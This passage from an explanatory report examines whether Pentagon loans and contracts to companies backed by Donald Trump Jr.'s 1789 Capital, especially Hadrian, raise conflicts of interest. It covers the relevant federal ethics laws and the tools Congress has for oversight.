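The 79 percent needs a comparison, because the Pentagon was spending more on startups in general. Federal obligations to national security companies backed by venture capital or private equity rose 22 percent in fiscal year 2025, to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). If that rate had continued, spending would have grown by about a third over 500 days:

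Growth over 500 days = 1.22^(500 ÷ 365) − 1 = 31%

CNN's figures imply that the ten companies received roughly $890 million in the Biden period. If that amount had grown by 31 percent, they would have received about $1.17 billion. They received about $430 million more than that.

Influence is only one possible reason for this difference. 1789 Capital invests in companies from their third major funding round onwards, according to one of its partners in ION Analytics' *1789 Capital targets breakout returns from late-stage US innovation*. Such companies have often already found customers and are growing fast. One large contract could also account for most of the $430 million. The 22 percent covers a year that began under Biden, so spending on similar companies may have grown faster in 2026. If it rose by 53 percent a year, the whole 79 percent would be ordinary.

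A person familiar with the thinking at 1789 Capital told the *Washington Post* that the firm's partners saw early that the United States would need to rebuild its industry and defense base. This is plausible, so a fair comparison should use companies in the same favored industries.

Rare earths offer a rough version of that test. Particle News' *Pentagon Credit Office Commits About $1.2 Billion to U.S. Rare‑Earth Processors* reports that OSC promised $500 million to Phoenix Tailings and $725 million to Energy Fuels. The House Democrats' letter doesn't name either as a 1789 Capital company. Vulcan's loan therefore wasn't unusually large for its industry, at least by later standards. But the comparison is imperfect because companies without ties to Trump Jr. may have other connections. Newswav's *The Trump administration is putting millions into a minerals company* reports that USA Rare Earth,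 which was offered up to $1.3 billion in federal loans, raised private money through Cantor Fitzgerald, a firm that the commerce secretary's sons manage.

Companies that OSC turned down would make an even better comparison. One is Patriot Critical Minerals, a tungsten miner in Nevada. It hired a lobbyist who knew someone connected to the office and got a meeting, but Pentagon records show that OSC had rejected it for a loan. Its chief executive, Brodie Sutherland, told Faturechi that he hoped companies didn't "need to be chums with Trump Jr." to get funding. Under Biden, OSC took open applications. People who have worked with the office say its new leaders rely more on their personal networks to find companies. This could help well-connected investors even if nobody asks for special treatment.

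None of these comparisons weakens the evidence on Vulcan, which comes from records and officials rather than from a coincidence of dates. If the White House stepped in for one 1789 Capital company, it is more likely to have done so for another. That is a good reason to examine Hadrian's loan closely, but any conclusion about Hadrian still needs evidence about Hadrian itself.

### What the president and his son have said

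The House Democrats said President Trump had acknowledged that his two eldest sons get "inside information" on "almost anything" they undertake. The original interview, which CNBC (2026) recorded on 2 July, does not support this reading. Trump was complaining that the presidency touches so much of the economy that any purchase by his children can look like a conflict of interest. He said that if they bought a cupcake company, people would point to his energy policy because baking uses energy, and if they bought an efficient truck, people would say "they have inside information."

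The Democrats joined two of Trump's phrases and omitted his reference to cupcakes. In context, Trump was almost certainly describing what critics would say, and he did not say that he had told his sons about any government decision. But he accepted that his office creates conflicts for his children almost everywhere. He said he tells them to "stay away from as much as you can", which is hard to reconcile with his eldest son's investments in Pentagon contractors.

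Trump Jr. has no dealings with federal officials "as part of his role" at companies he backs or advises, his spokesperson told the *Washington Post*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that he doesn't sit on 1789 Capital's investment committee, although he helps the firm find investments.

The spokesperson's wording doesn't rule out contact in other roles, and Trump Jr. has had some influence over the Pentagon. After the 2024 election he helped screen candidates for its top jobs and looked for people who wanted to spend more on drones. In October 2025 he told a conference in Saudi Arabia that his firm understood the administration's plans because "we helped craft some of that messaging". Neither fact shows that he sought money for a particular company, but officials who knew he had helped choose their bosses might be reluctant to turn down a company he had invested in.

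Trump Jr. responded to the corruption accusation at an Axios event in November 2026. "I can see what they are saying. It doesn't make it so," he said, according to Swenson. He said he had been an investor for decades and rejected the idea that he should "sit in a corner, suck my thumb and wait" for 12 years until his family was out of politics.

Few critics ask for that much. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University, opposes a legal ban on business between presidents' relatives and companies that seek federal contracts, because so many companies seek them. She thinks the two brothers should choose to avoid such investments. Trump Jr. could do so and still invest in the many businesses that don't depend on Pentagon money.

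## Do federal ethics laws cover the president's adult son?

Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not cover Donald Trump Jr., because he has no government job. The main criminal law on conflicts exempts the president, and it does not treat an adult child's investments as an official's own. The Pentagon could therefore lend Hadrian $15 billion without anyone breaking that law, even if 1789 Capital made a large profit. Laws on bribery, fraud and insider trading do apply to private citizens, but prosecutors would need proof of a payment, a false statement or leaked information. Nobody has published such proof about Hadrian.

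### The criminal law on conflicts of interest

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. It applies to officials who take part "personally and substantially", which can mean giving advice as well as making the decision (U.S. Code, 2012). The official must know about the interest, and the matter must be specific, such as a contract or an application. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or five years if the offense is willful.

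An official can break this law without owning anything. Section 208 also counts the financial interests of:

- the official's spouse and minor children
- a general partner in a business
- an organization where the official is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a future job

Adult children are not on the list. Congress had a sensible reason to leave them out, since parents usually control a minor child's money, while adult children have their own finances. But the results can be odd. An OSC analyst who owned a single Hadrian share would need a written waiver to work on the loan, because the exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded companies. If instead the analyst's 30-year-old son owned $100 million of Hadrian shares, the analyst could approve the loan without breaking section 208.

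The president's exemption comes from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, under which "officer" and "employee" in section 208 "shall not include the President". Vice presidents, members of Congress and federal judges are exempt too. Congress added this wording in 1989. The usual justification is that nobody else can exercise the president's powers, so he could not do the job if he had to step aside whenever his own money was at stake. According to The New York Times, President Trump has pointed out that conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to him.

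Ending the exemption would not be enough to cover the Hadrian loan, because Trump Jr. is 48 and his investments would still not count as his father's under section 208. The president's annual financial disclosure also omits them because it covers only the president, his wife and any dependent children.

Trump Jr. would have to obey section 208 himself if he took a government job. His sister Ivanka and her husband, Jared Kushner, both took government jobs in the first term. The Global Anticorruption Blog (2017) recounted the Justice Department lawyers' argument that year that the president would ask for Kushner's advice anyway, so it was better for Kushner to have a formal post with disclosure and conflict rules. No member of the family has a post in the second administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Family business* (2025).

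Even a temporary, unpaid government post can bring someone under section 208. Trump Jr. helped screen candidates for senior Pentagon jobs after the 2024 election, but he did so for the presidential transition team, which is not part of the government. That work therefore did not subject him to the ethics rules for Pentagon employees.

### The rules on impartiality and misuse of office

Two regulations go further than section 208, although breaking them is not in itself a crime. One is the impartiality rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). It applies to matters with named parties. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, a CDC staff guide, gives a pending loan as an example.

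An official should step aside from a matter if someone with whom they have a "covered relationship" is a party or represents one, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. Covered relationships include close relatives, business contacts and employers from the past year. The agency can still let the official take part if it decides that its need for them outweighs the concern.

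The party to this loan would be Hadrian, not Trump Jr. or 1789 Capital. So the main part of the rule might not apply even to an official who was closely related to Trump Jr. But the rule also tells employees to go through the same process if any other circumstances could raise doubts, and it gives two examples from the Pentagon:

- An employee tests aircraft electronics from a contractor whose human resources department has just hired the employee's adult child. The employee can reasonably keep working, because the child's job has nothing to do with the electronics.
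- An employee leads the testing of a jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend is in charge of promoting it. Friends are not "covered", but the employee can reasonably conclude that people would doubt the tests.

An official close to Trump Jr. would fall between these examples. Unlike the human resources worker, Trump Jr. could profit from the loan, but nobody has shown that he promotes Hadrian to the Pentagon.

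#### OSC's staff and director

Most of OSC's staff probably have no personal tie to Trump Jr., but they work for his father, who can fire the political appointees above them. The rule does not list this as a covered relationship. If it did, every political appointee at the Pentagon might have to step aside, leaving nobody senior to approve or reject the loan. Recusal works only when a colleague without the conflict can take over, so it can't solve a conflict that starts with the president.

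The rules are more useful for checking OSC officials' own ambitions. ProPublica reported that the office's new leaders came from Wall Street and have been recruiting others from finance. In a leaked presentation, a headhunter seemed to suggest that a job there could later help recruits raise their own investment funds, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon had approved the presentation.

An official discussing a job with 1789 Capital could not work on Hadrian's loan, because section 208 treats a prospective employer's financial interests like the official's own. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires senior officials to report such negotiations within three business days. An official who had only a general hope that Hadrian's investors might one day back the official's own fund would not break either rule.

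If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the conflict, he would decide for himself whether to take part, after consulting the Pentagon's ethics official. The regulations give every agency head this power.

#### A White House adviser

The second regulation bars officials from using their office "for the private gain of friends, relatives" or business contacts. One of its examples resembles Peter Navarro's request for the Vulcan loan. In the example, a friend asks a Commerce Department employee to find out why another office in the department is late in issuing the friend's export license. The employee breaks the rule by raising the delay at a staff meeting and asking colleagues to speed up the license.

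Like the employee in the example, Navarro pressed another office to act, and a friend stood to gain. But the employee acted at the friend's request, and nobody has shown that Trump Jr. asked Navarro for anything. Navarro, who also had policy reasons for the request, dismissed the reporting as "fake news", according to ProPublica.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show that Navarro misused his office. The impartiality rule is a bigger problem for him. An official should talk to an ethics lawyer before helping a close friend's company get $620 million, and the White House has not said whether Navarro did. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that presidential aides should not intervene in agencies' lending at all, especially when the president's family could profit.

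### When is a conflict illegal?

Many conflicts of interest are legal. Whether one is illegal depends on who the official is and whose money is at stake. The table applies the rules to people who might work on Hadrian's loan. All of the examples except the last are invented.

| Official | Who has a financial interest in Hadrian | Can the official work on the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| OSC analyst | The analyst, who owns one share | Not without a waiver; otherwise a crime |
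| OSC analyst | The analyst's 15-year-old daughter | Not without a waiver; otherwise a crime |
| OSC analyst | 1789 Capital, which is discussing a job with the analyst | Not without a waiver; otherwise a crime |
| OSC analyst | The analyst's 30-year-old son | Not a crime, but the analyst should get ethics advice |
| White House adviser | A close friend | Not a crime, but the adviser should get ethics advice |
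| The president | His adult son | Yes; neither section 208 nor the two regulations apply |

Enforcement is weak even where the rules apply. An agency disciplines its own employees, with anything from a reprimand to dismissal, and outsiders cannot sue over a breach of the regulations. In 2017 the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway urged television viewers to buy Ivanka Trump's products. The head of the Office of Government Ethics recommended that the White House consider disciplining her, but it did not discipline her. Criminal cases are also rare. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted two prosecutions under section 208 in fiscal year 2026.

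### Bribery, fraud and insider trading

#### Bribery

To convict someone of bribery, prosecutors must prove that the person "corruptly" gave or promised an official something of value to influence an official act, or that the official took it in return for being influenced. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to the U.S. Code (2018). A lesser crime, giving or taking a reward because of an official act, carries a maximum of two years and does not require proof of a corrupt bargain.

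Bribery law is broader than section 208 in one respect, because the benefit can go to "any other person or entity". If Hadrian had sold 1789 Capital cheap shares in return for the president's support, that could be bribery even if the president received nothing. There is no sign of such a deal. T. Rowe Price and JPMorganChase invested alongside 1789 Capital, and nobody has reported that 1789 Capital paid less than they did.

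An official who helped Hadrian because of loyalty to the president, without anyone being paid or promised anything, would not be guilty of bribery. This is probably the biggest gap between what the public would call corrupt and what prosecutors could charge.

The bribery law applies to presidents, but in 2024 the Supreme Court gave them broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, which would make a case against a president very difficult. That immunity does not cover Trump Jr.

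#### Fraud

Fraud requires a deliberate lie told to obtain money or property, such as inventing customer orders in a loan application. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the contractor means to do the work. But having a well-connected investor is not a lie, and nobody has accused Hadrian of misleading OSC.

Prosecutors can also charge officials with depriving the public of their honest services, but in 2010 the Supreme Court limited that charge to bribes and kickbacks. The charge is even harder to use against someone outside government. In 2023 the court overturned the conviction of Joseph Percoco, who took money to influence New York's state government while he was running the governor's re-election campaign. The justices found the jury instructions too vague about when a private citizen owes the public honest services.

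#### Insider trading

An insider-trading case over Hadrian would need proof that:

- someone passed on important information that the public did not have
- doing so broke a duty to keep it secret
- 1789 Capital bought shares because of it
- the people involved knew what they were doing

The person who gave the tip must also have benefited, but courts count a gift of information to a relative or friend as a benefit. The STOCK Act of 2012 states that federal officials, including the president, owe a duty of secrecy. So a president who told his son about a coming contract could be breaking the law if he expected his son to trade on it. In a similar example from the federal ethics regulations, a Navy employee who learns that a small company will win a Navy contract may not buy its shares or advise relatives to buy them before the Navy announces the award.

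Insider trading law covers private shares like Hadrian's, but a case involving them is harder to prove. On a stock exchange, a buyer with secret information takes advantage of a seller who lacks it. In a funding round, the seller is the company, which normally knows more about its own contracts than any investor does. So Hadrian would probably have done nothing wrong by telling its January investors about the coming Navy deal.

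The situation would be different if a Navy official tipped off the buyer before Hadrian knew the decision, or if the buyer purchased shares from an employee or early investor who had not heard the news. Even then, investigators would have no daily share price to show how much the secret was worth. Prosecutors also could not use a 2002 securities-fraud law, one of their broader tools, because it covers only companies that file public reports with the SEC.

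### Are there "clear violations"?

In their August letter to 1789 Capital, House Judiciary Committee Democrats described two possibilities: officials were steering decisions to benefit the firm or giving it advance information. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that either way, these practices were "clear violations" of laws on conflicts of interest, political insider trading, exploitation of public office and fraud.

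He overstated the case. The letter does not cite a statute for any of the four allegations, and the conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president or his son. The ban on exploiting public office applies to officials such as Navarro, but not to Trump Jr. Insider trading and fraud laws could apply to 1789 Capital, but the letter cites fast growth and good timing as evidence and does not identify an inside tip or a false statement.

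Raskin would have a stronger case if investigators proved the facts he suspects. An official who steered a contract to a friend's firm to enrich it would break the misuse-of-office rule, and one who leaked contract news to an investor might be committing a crime. Those suspicions are a reason to investigate, but the "clear violations" he describes are what he hopes an investigation will find.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants much stricter ethics laws, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about profiteering around the presidency. It wrote that "little if any of this profiteering is illegal" because the rules have gaps and are hard to enforce. This reading is more convincing, especially because it comes from a critic of the conduct.

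### Would the 2020 pandemic law have barred the loan?

Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. Section 4019 of the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of 2020, barred some federal aid to companies in which the family of a president, vice president, cabinet secretary or member of Congress had a "controlling interest". Children of any age counted as family, as did sons- and daughters-in-law. A company's top executives had to certify that it was eligible.

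A ban like this avoids the main weakness of recusal because it applies to the borrower. It doesn't require anyone to prove what an official was thinking or any official to step aside.

The law covered only certain aid from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, so it does not affect OSC. If it did, Hadrian would probably still qualify. The U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest* defines a controlling interest as at least 20 percent of any class of a company's shares, by votes or value, and adds relatives' holdings together. 1789 Capital's stake is likely 5 percent or less, far below that threshold, though Faturechi and Davis were told only that it is a "minority stake", a term that could also describe a controlling interest of 25 percent.

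Trump Jr. himself would receive even less. With a 5 percent stake and the hypothetical profit split used earlier, he would get 0.25 percent of any rise in Hadrian's value.

The words "any class" could make the test much stricter. Startups often issue a new series of shares in each funding round. If each series counted as a separate class, 1789 Capital would have needed the following amounts to reach 20 percent:

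| Round | Amount raised | 20 percent of the round |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $260 million | $52 million |
| January 2026 | About $150 million (estimate) | About $30 million |
| August 2026 | $1.37 billion | $274 million |

The January estimate comes from subtracting Hadrian's earlier funding from the roughly $630 million it had raised before August. An investment of that size would be normal for 1789 Capital, so the fund could have passed the threshold in January. Hadrian's lawyers could reasonably point out that several series often belong to one class of preferred shares, and that Trump Jr. does not control the fund's holdings because he is one of several partners and has no seat on the investment committee.

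Time reported that Congress exempted the Paycheck Protection Program, which made pandemic loans to small businesses, from the ban, and that the agency in charge waived one of its own ethics rules, which applied to stakes of 10 percent or more. In December 2020, lawmakers added a conflict-of-interest section for the program's next round, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

### Does the Pentagon have a rule of its own?

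The Pentagon has not publicly cited any OSC rule that bars loans to companies partly owned by the president's family, or that requires borrowers to disclose such investors. Warren and other Democratic senators asked the Pentagon about the Vulcan loan and whether conflicts of interest had affected awards to companies linked to Trump Jr. In its reply, the Pentagon explained how it handles its employees' own investments but did not address those of the president's family, ProPublica reported.

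If OSC had a rule against such loans, the Pentagon would probably have mentioned it. Any careful lender asks who owns a borrower, so OSC may well know the size of 1789 Capital's stake, but the public does not.

The Trump family's voluntary ethics policy does not seem to cover 1789 Capital either. According to Executive Functions' *The Meme Coin Is Just the Beginning*, the 2025 policy applies to the president's trust and to the Trump Organization and its subsidiaries and affiliates. 1789 Capital is a separate firm with other founders. The article also describes the policy as more permissive than the one from Trump's first term.

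### Should Congress change the law?

Painter called the Vulcan loan "corruption we pay for", and the Brennan Center wants significant reforms. The White House and the Trump Organization deny that the family's business dealings raise any ethical problem, according to PBS. Trump Jr. said "Frankly, it's gotten old" when asked about the issue at a cryptocurrency conference.

There is also a principled case against a ban. Adult children did not choose their parents' careers, and Kathleen Clark objects that a broad ban could shut relatives out of much of the economy because so many companies seek federal contracts.

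A narrower law could meet most of these objections. Congress could require companies that apply for large federal loans to disclose any stake held by the president's close relatives, including a share of a fund's profits. It could also require someone the president cannot easily fire to review the loan. Trump Jr. could keep his job, Hadrian could still apply, and the public would know how much Trump Jr. stood to gain. A ban with a 20 percent threshold would be simpler, but it would not cover Hadrian.

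Many people proposed enforceable conflict-of-interest rules for presidents while Joe Biden was in office, but the proposals "got nowhere", according to Executive Functions. One was a 2024 House bill from James Comer, a Republican, and Katie Porter, a Democrat, that would have required presidents to disclose more about their own and their relatives' finances.

A more recent House bill, the MEME Act of 2025, would ban presidents and other senior officials from launching or promoting financial products such as crypto tokens. The ban extends to spouses and dependent children, so it would not cover Trump Jr., and the bill does not address federal loans. Any bill that has not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

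## How has Congress responded, and what can it find out?

Democrats in Congress have been writing to the Pentagon about 1789 Capital since January 2026, but nobody has had to answer them. In January 2027 they take control of both chambers, and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. A subpoena should be a fairly good way to learn the size of 1789 Capital's stake in Hadrian. Messages inside the White House and the Pentagon will be much harder to get, and the government could pay out a loan long before a court ordered their release.

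### The letters about Vulcan

The first letters were about 1789 Capital's companies in general. On 22 January 2026 Warren and two other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Andy Kim, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon's reply covered only its own employees' investments. On 24 March Warren and Blumenthal wrote back that the Pentagon seemed "oblivious" to the risk of corruption from the Trump family's investments.

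ProPublica's report on Peter Navarro's role in the Vulcan loan prompted a sharper letter on 2 June from Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Mazie Hirono and Representatives Jason Crow and Mike Levin (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They gave Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, two weeks to explain who had told Navarro to contact the Pentagon, whether the president knew, and what ethics review came first.

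In their last question, they asked for a list of every contact between the White House and defense or commerce officials about any company, not just Vulcan, in which 1789 Capital or the president's two eldest sons held a stake. Hadrian was not among the five companies they named as examples, but the request covered it because 1789 Capital had owned Hadrian shares for almost a year. A full answer would have shown whether the White House discussed Hadrian with those officials before the Army and Navy awards in March.

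In an August letter to Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026) quoted Trump Jr. as telling reporters in February 2025 that he was "very involved in the strategic decisions" about where to invest. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he is a partner who mainly finds deals and raises money. But he could have shaped the firm's strategy without a vote on each investment, so the remark doesn't prove that he chose Vulcan or Hadrian.

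### The inspector general's audit

On 5 August, Warren, Blumenthal, Senator Tammy Duckworth and Representative Robert Garcia asked the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate $3.2 billion in awards to companies tied to the president's sons, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion* (2026). The total came from the *Washington Post*'s count of awards to 15 companies.

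An audit followed on 20 November. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks* (2026) linked it to the lawmakers' complaints. The order of events supports that link, but the audit objective Dewey quoted mentions neither the Trump family nor 1789 Capital. The auditors will check whether the Pentagon followed the law when it made awards to startups, focusing on its "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information".

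Those two controls match the two main suspicions about 1789 Capital, influence and advance knowledge. The auditors plan to sample contracts, loans and share purchases, giving priority to the largest. They also want to cover industries such as rare earths, drones, rocketry and "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

Hadrian's $900 million from the Navy is an obvious choice for the auditors' sample because of its size. The Pentagon has not awarded the proposed loan, so the loan is a less obvious choice. The auditors could still examine OSC's lending procedures while the talks continue, and a warning about weak controls would be most useful before OSC commits to the loan.

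The inspector general can read Pentagon records without a subpoena, including internal advice that the administration might refuse to show Congress, and can subpoena companies. But the office has little power over the White House, and an audit of procedures would not investigate a particular person. Auditors might find that OSC kept no record of outside contacts about its loans, but still not learn whether there were any. Such audits often take a year or more.

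The office's independence is another concern. President Trump fired the Pentagon's previous inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The office's staff may do the work well, but they know the president can also remove Storch's successor.

### Raskin's investigation

Representative Jamie Raskin wrote to 1789 Capital on 26 August. He gave the firm two weeks to provide:

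- a list of every company it had invested in
- its communications with federal officials
- records about government actions that might affect the firm or its companies
- records about its decision to hire Trump Jr.
- the research it did before each investment

Raskin also told the firm to preserve its messages to members of the administration, including those on encrypted apps such as Signal. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Answers from Donald Trump Jr.’s 1789 Capital* (2026) presented Vulcan, Juul and Polymarket as the main cases. Raskin's letter did not mention Hadrian, even though the company had won its Army and Navy awards five months earlier.

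The list of companies is the simplest item and could be one of the most useful, because investigators could use it to count how many of 1789 Capital's companies received nothing from the government. The request for research on every investment is much broader. It would cover private business plans of companies with no connection to federal money, and a court might well narrow it.

#### 1789 Capital's reply

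The firm's lawyers responded in September, accusing Raskin of treating separate entities as one, describing deals wrongly and contradicting his own sources, Axios reported. Their clearest example was Public Square, which had been taken public by Omeed Malik's shell company, separate from the firm. The same correction applies to the gun seller GrabAGun, which merged with a second shell company that Malik led.

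These errors are minor, since Malik is also 1789 Capital's president. The complaint about sources is stronger. Raskin's letter misrepresents the president's CNBC interview, which is the closest thing to an admission that it cites.

The lawyers also objected that Raskin had made accusations first and then demanded confidential records in the hope of finding evidence. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats replied that the firm's letter was "not worth the paper it is printed on" and that the inquiry would continue. In November the firm's attorney, Bill Burck, complained that Raskin himself "never bothered to reply", according to Swenson.

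Burck's side is right to object to the tone of Raskin's letter but wrong about the law, because Congress does not need proof of wrongdoing before it investigates. The Supreme Court has required only that an inquiry could help lawmakers write or review laws, and in 1975 it accepted that some inquiries would lead nowhere. But Congress may not investigate simply to punish or expose someone. Raskin invited the firm's objection by announcing "clear violations" of law, which sounds like a prosecutor's job. His inquiry would be easier to defend if he asked whether the conflict-of-interest laws should cover presidents' adult children.

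#### The letter to Hadrian

On the evening of 23 November Raskin wrote to Hadrian, Juul, Polymarket and GrabAGun. He asked each company for two years of communications with 1789 Capital, along with other documents. His letter to Hadrian went to Chris Power, the chief executive.

Published accounts of that letter describe the March contracts and do not mention a loan. Swenson wrote that Raskin cited nearly $1 billion from the Army and Navy. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026) refers to $1 billion in taxpayer funds. ProPublica reported the loan the next day. Raskin would almost certainly have led with a sum 15 times as large if he had known about it.

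The request may cover the loan anyway. Two years of communications would include anything Hadrian told 1789 Capital about its talks with OSC, and Dewey reported that Raskin wanted to know how far the companies "benefited, or stand to benefit" from government decisions. The request would probably not cover Hadrian's application or its emails with Pentagon staff, so Raskin would need a second request for those.

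Hadrian did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the letter.

### What changes in January 2027

Raskin is due to become chairman of the Judiciary Committee when the new Congress begins. In November, PBS News and other outlets that carried Swenson's story still described him as the ranking member. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority and cannot issue subpoenas alone. Recent chairs of the committee could issue subpoenas without a committee vote, and Raskin can expect the same power once the committee adopts its rules.

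He will not be the only one. Garcia is in line to lead the House Oversight Committee, and he sent letters in November telling members of the Trump family, including Trump Jr., to preserve documents. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's main investigative subcommittee. Several committees asking for the same records could slow each other down, so it would help if they agreed on which one investigates Hadrian.

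#### If someone refuses a subpoena

The House or Senate can vote to hold a person in contempt, a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. It declined to prosecute Barack Obama's attorney general in 2012 and Joe Biden's in 2024, after each withheld material over which the president claimed executive privilege.

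Navarro is the best-known recent exception. He ignored a subpoena from the House committee investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department, by then under President Biden, prosecuted him, and a jury convicted him in 2023. He said Trump had told him to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, but the judge found no good evidence of this.

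Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a contempt case, so a new administration could charge someone who had refused a subpoena under this one. Hadrian's executives might therefore worry more about 2029 than 2027, though President Trump could prevent a prosecution by issuing a pardon before he leaves office.

Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. That tends to be quicker against a private company than against the executive branch:

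| Who had the records or testimony | Subpoena | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage, a classified-ads website | October 2015 | Court ordered it to comply in August 2016 | 10 months |
| Don McGahn, former White House counsel | April 2019 | Testified in June 2021 after a settlement | 2 years 1 month |
| Mazars, Trump's accounting firm | April 2019 | Settled in September 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
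| Justice Department, on a failed gun-trafficking operation | October 2011 | Court ordered release of documents in January 2016 | 4 years 3 months |

The most encouraging precedent for Congress, Backpage, was a Senate case. A 1978 law lets the Senate sue private parties who defy its subpoenas, if the full Senate approves the suit. The House has no such law. Some judges have let it sue anyway, but in the McGahn case an appeals panel ruled that it needed a law to do so. The full appeals court set that ruling aside, and the two sides settled before the court could decide the question.

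Congress can wait years for even a private company's records if they concern the president, as it did in Trump v. Mazars. In 2020 the Supreme Court told judges in that case to examine congressional subpoenas for a president's personal information more closely than others. The dispute also covered bank records of Trump's children and businesses. Lawyers for the president or 1789 Capital could try to extend that protection to Hadrian's dealings with the firm. The argument looks weaker here because other people founded 1789 Capital and the president has no known stake in it.

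These delays matter more for a loan than for most scandals. OSC pushed Vulcan's loan through in weeks. If Hadrian's loan closed in summer 2027 and a court ruled in 2028, Congress would learn how the government made the decision only after some of the money had been spent.

#### Money as leverage

Congress may get further by using its power over spending. If officials estimate the risk cautiously, OSC's $500 million for expected losses is probably too little for Hadrian's loan, and the administration might need more from the new Congress. Democrats could offer the money on condition that borrowers disclose their owners and that OSC report outside contacts about each loan. They could also put such conditions in the annual defense bill, where the president could reject them only by vetoing the whole bill.

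Lawmakers could also ask for help from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue to get them. But in November 2026, Trump's nominee to run the GAO for a 15-year term was Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had served. The Senate would have reason to test that promise because the budget office supervises OSC's estimates of loan losses.

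### The executive order on contractors

President Trump signed an order on 20 November that could make Hadrian less willing to cooperate. The audit was announced the same day, and Raskin's letter followed three days later. The order, published in The White House's *PROTECTING THE EXECUTIVE'S PRIVILEGES AND ENHANCING EFFICIENCIES IN FEDERAL CONTRACTING* (2026), applies to all federal contractors and subcontractors, of which there are tens of thousands.

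A contractor that Congress contacts about its work or communications with the executive branch must immediately tell the White House and the agency it works for, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). It must then agree on a response with them and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. If it doesn't, agencies must consider canceling its contracts or suspending it from new ones. Wakeman's *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (2026) gives a similar summary for the defense industry.

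Four days earlier, Will Scharf, the president's counsel, had already told executive branch agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. He also reminded Democrats that they were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone to comply, according to NPR's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

#### Why it matters so much to Hadrian

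Swenson pointed out that the order could complicate Raskin's inquiry for at least one of the four companies, Hadrian, because it is a federal contractor. Juul, Polymarket and GrabAGun depend mainly on regulators and customers, so a threat to cancel contracts would have little effect on them. Hadrian could lose up to $980 million from the Army and Navy. The order would cover it even without those awards, because it supplies Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril.

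Under long-standing federal rules, a company suspended from federal contracts is generally barred from federal loans as well. Hadrian would therefore risk $15 billion in possible borrowing if it gave Congress records that the White House wanted to keep private. Even without an explicit threat, a company negotiating a loan with the administration has strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

Until January, Hadrian can safely decline to answer, because it has no legal duty to respond to a letter from the minority. If it were subpoenaed, it would face a choice that Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, described as one between an existential risk to the business now and contempt proceedings later. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, also warned that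 the executive order might force contractors to risk contempt.

#### Is the order legal?

Raskin called the order "blatantly unlawful" and said contractors have a "duty and a right to speak truthfully when Congress calls". Garcia called it part of an attack on Congress's constitutional right to conduct oversight. Akerman (2026) wrote in *TRUMP IS SHAKING DOWN GOVERNMENT CONTRACTORS TO OBSTRUCT CONGRESS* that the order was meant to stop contractors from obeying subpoenas. The White House answered in a fact sheet that some congressional leaders had been "harassing private companies" to get confidential government information.

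The White House has a reasonable case for the duty to give notice. A contractor may hold military secrets or drafts of government decisions, and it can't waive the president's privilege. Timely notice lets the administration object before the contractor hands over the documents.

The executive branch has objected to a congressional subpoena of a private company before. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court did not rule entirely for either side and pushed them to negotiate over which documents congressional staff could see. The administration could likewise sue to stop Hadrian from complying with a subpoena, but a judge rather than the White House would then make the final decision.

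The duty to withhold is harder to defend, because a company can't normally use a contract or an executive order to avoid complying with a valid subpoena. Executive privilege also protects only advice within the government, which is narrower than "whatever the administration considers privileged". Most emails between Hadrian and 1789 Capital should fall outside it, because both are private companies.

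Hadrian's loan proposal is a harder case, but the company wrote it to get money for itself, not to advise the president. In a 2001 public-records case, the Supreme Court refused to treat documents from outsiders seeking their own benefit as internal government deliberations. That ruling did not concern Congress, but its reasoning fits a loan applicant well.

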